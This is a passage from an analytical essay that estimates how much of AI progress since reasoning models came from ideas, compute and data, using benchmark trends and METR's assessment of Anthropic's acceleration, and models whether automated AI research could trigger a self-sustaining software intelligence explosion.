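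Some of the cheapest successors are poor evidence of how difficult the idea was, because their developers trained them on another model's reasoning. A company can do this without knowing how to produce such reasoning itself. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* cites a comparison from the first R1 paper in which a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while one trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

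The replications therefore show that the idea was cheap to use once someone had demonstrated it, but they show much less about how hard it was to find. An idea that spreads this fast also prompts many companies to raise their spending at the same time, which makes it even harder to tell whether the gains came from the idea or the spending.

### Ideas that need scale

Research on pre-training shows how easily an analyst can mistake spending for a stream of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress:

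capability = A × T

T is training compute, and A, the quality of the algorithms, is whatever improvement compute does not explain. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 100. If T rises to 100 and the algorithms stay the same, capability rises to 10,000. An analyst using the usual formula would see a hundredfold gain from ten times the compute and wrongly credit the remaining factor of ten to better algorithms.

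Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found signs of this effect in language models. In their experiments with small models, most individual changes saved less than half the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. The main exception was the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. They extended the trends to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both scale-dependent changes, accounted for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

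The measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, even if nobody changes the design. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage and so shows no progress.

Their extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to published results, found that changes in the slope of the scaling curves had contributed very little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that growing compute may have led researchers to favour methods that suit large scales. In that case, they might find more methods that work at small scales if compute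 stopped growing.

Gundlach and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may also have scale-dependent effects, though they did not study reasoning training. If so, the original idea could produce new gains with each better base model, and those gains would look like a series of new discoveries.

### Progress from data

Dividing progress into ideas and spending also leaves out data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) combined seven model designs with seven collections of training text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In small training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs improved it 3.7-fold.

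Multiplied together, those gains would come to 44x. But Patel and Han put the joint improvement at 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, so the two effects overlap. On a log scale, data account for about 92% of the joint gain if counted before model designs and about 52% if counted after. The order of counting therefore matters in real measurements too, although here a factor's share shrinks when it is counted last, while in the invented example it grew.

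Patel and Han also argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a measure of efficiency at a fixed budget does not capture. Some fixes to reinforcement learning similarly make longer runs possible by preventing them from collapsing.

For reasoning models, the important data are the training tasks. These can improve through spending, as when a company pays experts to write them, or through new ideas for generating or checking them. Tasks with reliable checkers were also much less useful before laboratories knew how to train on them. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. That improvement is evidence against attributing nearly all the gains to compute.

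### What a laboratory would have to publish

A laboratory could settle much of the question with an experiment like Patel and Han's. It would train a model with every combination of the 2024 and 2026 versions of the base model, training method, task set and reinforcement learning budget. That would take 16 runs, eight of them at the smaller budget. For a fair comparison, the laboratory would have to report scores at equal thinking lengths, on tests written after it had collected its training data.

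At the frontier, each of the eight large runs might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A laboratory could use smaller models or stop the runs early and extrapolate, but either shortcut could miss effects that appear only at scale. The laboratory would also have to publish the compute used for each released model, including compute used in failed runs, so that outsiders could check whether its two budgets were realistic.

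Outsiders could do part of this work. A team could train the public DeepSeek-V3-Base model with the best 2026 method, using the original R1 tasks and the 101,000 GPU-hours that R1-Zero took. This would cost about $200,000 and show how much better algorithms add to performance at the old compute budget. Applying R1-Zero's method to a large open model from 2023 would help explain why laboratories neglected reinforcement learning earlier. A big gain would mean that they had missed an opportunity, while a small one would suggest that base models were not yet ready.

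Only the laboratories can supply the history of this method. OpenAI, for example, would have to disclose when it first tried rewarding correct answers, which base models it used, how much compute it spent and how much the scores improved. If early attempts failed on weaker models and the same code later worked on GPT-4o, the base model made the difference. If OpenAI had never run a large test before, it had chosen to neglect the method.

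## Whether the fast phase has slowed: the record from 2024 to 2026

No laboratory has published such a history, so outsiders have to use general measures of model ability to judge how long the gains lasted. Two of these measures cover the years before o1 and the two years after it, and both show faster progress from 2024. One has scores up to November 2026 and shows no slowdown. The other has had no reliable results for the strongest models since May 2026.

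### The two yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A statistical method places models on one scale even when they have taken different tests, by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is. For a mathematics index on the same scale, Epoch AI uses this formula for each question:

chance of a correct answer = σ( discrimination × (ability − difficulty) )

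The function σ turns any number into a probability, and discrimination measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. A point has no fixed value in hours of work or money.

Epoch AI searched the best scores up to December 2025 for a break in the trend and found one in April 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is 90% faster. Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the earlier rate depends partly on them.

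The other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

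Horizons grow exponentially, so METR reports how long they take to double. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version with more tasks, and the doubling time depended heavily on which models it counted:

| Models counted | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17x |

The periods overlap, so the first row already includes the fast recent models. Epoch AI estimates a much milder acceleration in METR's data, of 40% in October 2024, but that estimate appears to predate the January revision. METR corrected a curve-fitting error in March 2026, so the January figures are also slightly out of date.

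### A break five months before o1

If progress really sped up in April 2024, o1-style training cannot have started it, because o1 appeared only in September.

The April date is not firm. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, Epoch AI notes that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual. A sudden jump in scores also makes the date less reliable, because a line that can bend but not jump fits best if it starts to climb before the jump. In Epoch AI's table of scores from September 2026, the best score was 126.2 in March 2023, 127.6 in April 2024 and 130.0 in June 2024, then jumped to 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 and 142.7 with the full o1 that December.

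One date in the older data may also have made the estimated break earlier. The table with the April estimate lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024. Epoch AI's 2026 table gives the May version 127.2 and a late September version 132.7. The older table therefore seems to list a September score under the May release, which would raise the best score before o1 from 130.0 to 132.3.

An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI avoids the problem by allowing a jump. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each one predicted the next six months. On the index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, two lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the result does not prove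 a clean break.

A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that laboratories had not trained models for such conditions. This fits the view that the acceleration elsewhere came from reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration.

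Ordinary models also improved faster after April 2024, which suggests that reasoning training doesn't explain all of the gains. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best score of any model rose by 15 points over that second period, so the gain for ordinary models was two-thirds as large.

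GPT-4.5 probably had far more pre-training compute than its predecessors, which explains some of this. Ordinary models may also have benefited indirectly from reasoning training. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the output of an early R1 model, and the *Tulu 3* recipe used checkable rewards to train a model that was not sold as a reasoner. In 2024, most likely, ordinary models began to improve faster and reasoning training then added a further jump.

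### Grading the forecasts

The best scores on the index since o1 give a direct test of the forecasts made in 2025. The last score in this table comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November:

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 15 |
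| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, by November 2026 | 11.5 | At least 27 |

Epoch AI's own fit to the data up to about 1 September 2026 is a straight line rising 14 points a year. That line reaches about 168 by 11 November, and Fable 5.2 scored 174. The exact rate in the last row means little, because the row covers a short period and the 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. No row shows any sign of a slowdown.

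In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the compute for reasoning training to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, after which progress might slow. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the compute has caught up. The slowdown has not appeared, although the scores up to September are weaker evidence of this than they look. If progress had dropped back to 8 points a year after December 2025, the best score on 1 September would have been about 161. It was actually 162.5, a difference well within the margin of error. By November, the slower pace would have reached only 162, which is 12 points below Fable 5.2's score. Epoch AI had allowed for this outcome, writing that better data or algorithms might keep reasoning models improving after compute growth slowed.

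In August 2025, Ho and Berg expected high returns to reasoning training for at least another year. That year has passed and the index has kept rising at the same pace, so their forecast has held up as far as anyone can tell. But the forecast covered only reasoning training, and the index reflects everything a company does to improve its models.

Ord expected only one or two more cheap tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute after late 2025. The index gives a rough estimate of how much those could have contributed. The step from o1 to o3, with ten times the compute, added 4.4 points. Two more steps of that size would add about 9, but the best score rose by almost 24 points between October 2025 and November 2026. Either a tenfold increase now adds many more points than it did in early 2025, or most of the rise came from something else. Ord's claim about compute may still be right,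 since he did not argue that all other sources of progress would stop. In a forum discussion in 2026, he said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, which can't be checked yet.

METR's horizons can't help settle the matter. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To place the 50% point accurately, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at least half of them. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the data, and small changes in the results move the estimate a long way. For a similar reason, METR declines to fit a curve that levels off, because slightly different data from the rising part alone would give very different ceilings. The same difficulty made the ceilings of single training runs hard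 to estimate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that benchmark gains are carrying over to real work inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. In September 2026, before this update, the writer Ramez Naam had interpreted OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat, which would mean that the gains were not carrying over.

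The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at a fixed success rate more than doubled in those seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, though these are OpenAI's own estimates and the tasks differ greatly. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models.

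### Anthropic's faster year

The strongest evidence of an acceleration in 2026 concerns a single company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

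That earlier period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so Anthropic's models improved even faster after the fast phase. The size of the change depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because earlier Anthropic models were better than their scores indicated, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

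Another reason, suggested by Epoch AI's public scores, is that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with OpenAI, and catching up does not make the frontier advance faster. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 a year from there to Fable 5.2. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, the same ratio as METR's. OpenAI's best score rose by about 17 points a year from April 2024 to GPT-5, and at nearly the same rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. So Anthropic improved more slowly than OpenAI until late 2025 and then overtook it.

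In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the record of released models alone is also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks METR's unpublished data on newer internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

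METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Slow growth in that period would make later growth look like an acceleration.

### Why the index cannot isolate reinforcement learning

The index can rise at a steady rate even when the contributions to it change greatly. Suppose reasoning training adds 8 points in one year and everything else adds 6. If reasoning training adds only 3 the next year while everything else adds 11, the index rises by 14 points both times. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that reasoning training was as productive as ever, even though its contribution had fallen by more than half.

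Epoch AI estimates that ordinary models improved by 6 points a year, which would leave 8 of the 14 points for reasoning training and whatever came with it. There is no such comparison for the later period, when returns were supposed to fall, because the last ordinary model to set a record in Epoch AI's table is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Even for the earlier period, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since Epoch AI notes that companies increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the length of models' reasoning within the same few months.

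Several other inputs have changed since then. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies could therefore let their models work much longer on each task. Training data also improved, and new pre-training runs produced stronger base models.

The jump to Mythos Preview shows how little outsiders learn about the causes of an advance even when a company discusses them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic, which credits human research and rules out significant help from AI but withholds the details as too sensitive. The article also lists a larger training run as a likely factor. The advance may have come from reinforcement learning, pre-training or both.

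AI assistance has since become a separate possible cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and it guesses that AI use accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic without AI would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times, which is still not a slowdown. But the guess is very uncertain, and if AI has contributed more than the whole acceleration, the underlying pace has fallen and AI assistance has hidden the drop.

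METR's finding about compute also does not show how Anthropic divides it. A company can keep its total compute growing at the old rate while moving a larger share into reinforcement learning, so the compute used for reinforcement learning may still be growing quickly.

No public series tracks the returns to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI published one for pre-training in November 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. It shows how the perplexity of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen over time. A matching series for reinforcement learning would give each model's scores just before and just after that stage.

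Anthropic appears to have much of this information. It showed METR separate records for pre-training and reinforcement learning, covering model strength, algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its conclusion that it saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Ord's expectation of a slowdown from 2027, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and says it is not confident in the result.

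## The feedback parameter and how reasoning gains enter it

If AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic, as METR believes, the speedup might compound, because better software would do more research and produce further improvements. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the feedback parameter r measures which effect is stronger. Most estimates of r use data from before o1. Adding the gains from post-training can double r or leave it almost unchanged, depending on what an analyst counts.

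### Deriving r

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. If A is the quality of AI software and R is research input, then

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and doubling the staff less than doubles the pace. The exponent β measures fishing-out. When β is positive, each percentage improvement takes more effort than the one before.

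Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Taking logarithms shows how that growth rate changes over time, where g_R is the growth rate of research input:

rate of change of ln g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

When software grows steadily, the left side is zero, so

g_A / g_R = λ / β = r

An analyst can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β separately, by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software by that of research input. If software triples each year (ln 3 ≈ 1.10) while research input doubles (ln 2 ≈ 0.69), r is 1.10 / 0.69, or about 1.6.

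Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

g_A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, and software grows faster as it improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

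Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how fast progress could accelerate. The 22 authors include university researchers and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They average published estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

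That speed depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to believe if they duplicate one another's work. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take more than three and a half years. With either λ, r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues point out, because software cannot improve past physical limits.

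### Estimates built on older data

To estimate r, analysts usually compare how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three fields of AI, counting the people who had published papers in each. This method works only if the number of researchers it misses has grown at the same rate as the number it counts.

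*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published in March by the research organisation Forethought, collected rates of progress in several fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image-recognition systems, every 4 to 6 months for translation systems, and every 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota. For language models, the paper used a doubling time of six months, a compromise between eight months for training and about four for the cost of running them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published in August, adjusted such evidence for the conditions of a fully automated laboratory.

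Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists these results along with an earlier one for computer chess:

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | None given | 1–4 |
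| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The range for Ho and Whitfill's third field is 0.38 to 2.71. Every range in the table includes values above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

The main downward adjustment in Forethought's August paper is for experiments. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and in this scenario the supply of it does not grow. The paper writes research input as

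R = labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

If compute stays fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies R by 2^α, so the return r falls from λ/β to α × λ/β. With α at 0.5, an r of 1.9 becomes 0.95. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending. If α equals the remaining third, their figure for language models falls to about 0.6. The August paper allows for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which should raise r. It gives a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

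Nobody knows how severe the compute limit would be. Chan and colleagues explain that it would probably rule out an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the limit would matter much less.

Reasoning training has little influence on any of these values. The main language-model data end in 2023, and Tadepalli lists computer vision as the basis for the August estimate. That paper's definition of software covers techniques like o1's, and it assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, much faster than pre-training efficiency alone has improved. Recent gains may therefore have influenced the starting speed in its simulation, but not the central estimate of whether progress accelerates.

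### Adding post-training

A good reason to count post-training is that the staff figures in the denominator often cover everyone at a company, including the people who build reasoning models. If the numerator covers only pre-training, it leaves out much of what those people produced, and r comes out too low. Chan and colleagues also list this omission as one reason the true value may be higher than existing estimates.

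*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives figures for both parts. Pre-training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and post-training adds a further factor of three. Together they make a ninefold improvement, and since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the logarithmic growth rate doubles. If research input triples each year, then

pre-training only: r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

with post-training: r = ln 9 / ln 3 = 2

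This one step takes r from the borderline to well above it. The doubling time of software falls from 7.6 months to 3.8.

However, the threefold figure for post-training is weak evidence about reasoning models. It is an informal estimate by Anthropic, and the study of post-training methods that the paper cites alongside it covers techniques mostly from 2022 and 2023, such as better prompts and tool use. The first reasoning models brought a larger gain, equivalent to roughly ten times the pre-training compute, but it came as a single jump. How much it adds to a yearly rate depends on how many years an analyst spreads it over.

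### Why r may not double

Many post-training gains require more inference compute, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges. This matters for automated research because it reduces the number of copies a laboratory can run. If a laboratory can run 30,000 copies of an ordinary model, it can run only 1,000 copies of a reasoning model that uses 30 times as much compute per task. Research capacity falls if the ordinary model could already do the work. Otherwise, the laboratory gains a new ability, but not the larger workforce that the formula assumes.

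Even a gain in training efficiency need not produce an equal gain in AI labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a result for language models in which halving the running cost takes a fourfold increase in effective training compute. AI labour would then grow with the square root of A, and

g_A = constant × A^(λ/2 − β)

Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2, so doubling r from 1 would bring it exactly to the threshold. The paper's own projection uses a more favourable exchange rate: doubling effective training compute halves running costs. A study of a simple board game supports that rate.

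A laboratory could also use the efficiency gain to train smarter models instead of cheaper ones. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, the square-root calculation underestimates the laboratory's benefit.

Post-training gains are also uneven across tasks. Forethought's March paper cites individual techniques that often improve efficiency more than fivefold and occasionally a hundredfold, but in particular domains. Suppose half of an AI research workload, measured by compute, becomes nine times as efficient and the other half only three times. The overall gain is

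1 / (0.5/9 + 0.5/3) = 4.5

The slower half makes up a growing share of the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same arithmetic to a case where AI can improve only one of two necessary algorithms. Progress speeds up briefly and then stalls, unless AI begins to improve the other algorithm too.

However, reasoning models have improved most in coding and mathematics, which AI researchers use constantly. The same paper shows that research can accelerate even if AI remains poor at most other work, because the condition for acceleration depends only on abilities that help find better algorithms. Gains in coding and mathematics may therefore help AI research more than a general benchmark would suggest.

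Another problem is that some of the gains came from spending, as the step from o1 to o3 probably did. In a software-only explosion, hardware is fixed, so a laboratory could not keep buying such gains. Chan and colleagues warn more generally that compute and software grew together, and that crediting software with the effects of compute makes estimates of r too high.

Research input grew too, and its growth belongs in the denominator. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates it as an average, weighted by each input's share of spending:

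g_R = staff share × staff growth + experiment share × experiment growth + AI labour share × AI labour growth

The paper sets g_R at ln 3 because staff and experiment compute each grow about threefold a year. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a logarithmic rate of at least 9.2 a year. If those agents averaged 5% of research spending, they would raise g_R from 1.10 to 1.50, or from threefold to 4.5-fold growth a year.

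The table shows how much these corrections could matter, leaving out the extra inference. Its assumptions are illustrative, including the assumption that half of the post-training gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from extra compute.

| What the analyst counts | Software growth per year | Input growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 3x | 3x | 1.0 |
| All post-training gains | 9x | 3x | 2.0 |
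| Gains on half the workload | 4.5x | 3x | 1.4 |
| Gains not due to extra compute | 5.2x | 3x | 1.5 |
| All gains, with AI labour as an input | 9x | 4.5x | 1.5 |
| All three corrections together | 3.8x | 4.5x | 0.9 |

Each correction on its own leaves r well above 1, but together they cancel the whole increase. A threefold yearly gain from post-training can therefore add little more than the doubling, unless smarter models are worth much more than a larger number of models.

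### Separate returns to efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's model splits software progress into efficiency and capability. It treats AI research as many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

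Efficiency alone fails because the tasks left to people hold up the rest. Capability alone fails because a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. The model therefore has two returns, and both must be above 1:

efficiency return = efficiency growth / research input growth

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × research input growth]

σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. When σ is 0, progress on one task can't make up for the other at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from models of the wider economy, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

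With efficiency growing at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, the efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The median capability return in Tadepalli's simulations is only 2.01, because the central inputs behind the 3.45 estimate are more favourable than the middle of their ranges.

Only some of these inputs come from the period of reasoning models:

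| Input | Growth rate per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in inference cost on GPQA Diamond (half the weight for efficiency) | 1.17 | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Three measures of training efficiency (the other half) | 0.67 on average | Roughly a decade from 2012 |
| METR's time horizon | 1.93 | Since 2023 |
| Research staff | 0.86 | Mostly since late 2022 |

The recent inference data alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36, and the older training data alone 0.78. The published figure is above 1 only because Tadepalli combines them. The recent estimate comes from a small set of open models, and its 90% interval, from 1.54x to 6.75x a year, corresponds to returns between 0.5 and 2.2. The older measures also differ. One, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, gives a growth rate of just 0.09.

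The capability return varies even more with the choice of period, but it stays well above 1. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and that the amount of work in longer tasks falls at a steady rate as that length increases. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute. Using METR's slower trend since 2019 instead of the one since 2023 would lower the capability return to 2.3, and the trend since 2024 would raise it to 5.1.

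The distribution of task lengths is a weaker point. Tadepalli fits it to the 15 METR tasks longer than four hours for which human working times were available. Lowering the cutoff to one hour makes the distribution much flatter, with more of the work in very long tasks, and cuts the capability return to about 1.4. If research tasks also could not substitute for one another at all, the return would fall to about 0.5.

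In this model, a reasoning system's ability to complete longer projects counts as capability. Doing a familiar task better or with fewer tokens counts as efficiency, while thinking longer on a task that an earlier system could already do counts against efficiency. The longer time horizons, which are the most visible gains since o1, therefore mostly raise the return to capability, which already looks high enough. The return to efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so the later fall in the tokens needed for a given score may matter more for an explosion than the first jump in ability did.

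Both returns are above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only what researchers have published. Better knowledge of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

The model also leaves out the compute that laboratories use for experiments. Counting it as a research input raises the denominator to about 1.15, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.80. On the other hand, the model may understate the value of AI with better research judgment than any person, because it treats such AI only as more efficient at that task.

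### Research productivity per index point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Cunningham and eight other economists and AI researchers, does not assume that AI already does all the research. It asks how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of software progress > 1

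The paper sets r, the return to research, at 1 because it assumes that software and research input both triple each year. A regression of index scores on training compute gives 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The paper assumes that better software raises the score in the same way as more compute, so the threshold is 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if that upgrade had made its research 15% more productive.

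The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit was unclear:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold. The authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. The authors also expect the gain per point to be growing, so the average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models. Chan and colleagues cite this work to support their view that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

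The 15% threshold depends heavily on leaving out post-training. The paper uses a threefold rate of progress in pre-training, but also cites two estimates that cover all training methods, 3.5x and 10x a year. Putting them into the same condition gives:

| Software progress per year | r | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3x, pre-training only | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x, all methods | 1.1 | 13% |
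| 10x, all methods | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x, the estimated gain of 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, and the paper's conclusion would reverse. Counting the rapid growth of coding agents as part of research input, as in the earlier example, would raise the threshold again, to about 10%. The staff survey is also too weak to support a conclusion that depends on a difference of one or two percentage points.

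The figure of 6.5 may also be too high. Like Ho and Berg's curve, the regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's pre-training compute, its 8.3-point lead on the index is only 3.6 points per unit. The threshold would then be 28% with pre-training alone and 13% with software improving tenfold a year, and the 9% estimate would be below both.

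Reasoning gains also affect the feedback parameter through the index, because the 16 points include whatever reasoning training added to benchmark scores. If some of those points came from competition mathematics and did little for AI research, they lower the average research gain per point. A large advance on the index can therefore make the feedback look weaker, even when the same model has made researchers more productive.

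The paper treats more efficient inference separately in an appendix. Better inference methods let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve both training and inference. This adds a second term to the condition, which can raise the total above 1 even when the main loop alone does not. Reducing the number of tokens that reasoning models use would contribute to this term.

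Evidence from METR suggests that this second loop is weak for now. In July 2026, METR tested how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spent more on inference and experiments. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task. That task was already heavily optimized, so it may have fewer easy improvements left than a laboratory's newer training methods.

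## What a young field does to estimates from 2024 to 2026 data

Most estimates of r divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. In a young field, software can grow very fast for a few years because it started from almost nothing, which makes the ratio too high. Reasoning training is a young field, so an r calculated only from the years since 2024 may be a poor guide to what automated research could achieve later.

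### An example in which r is 1

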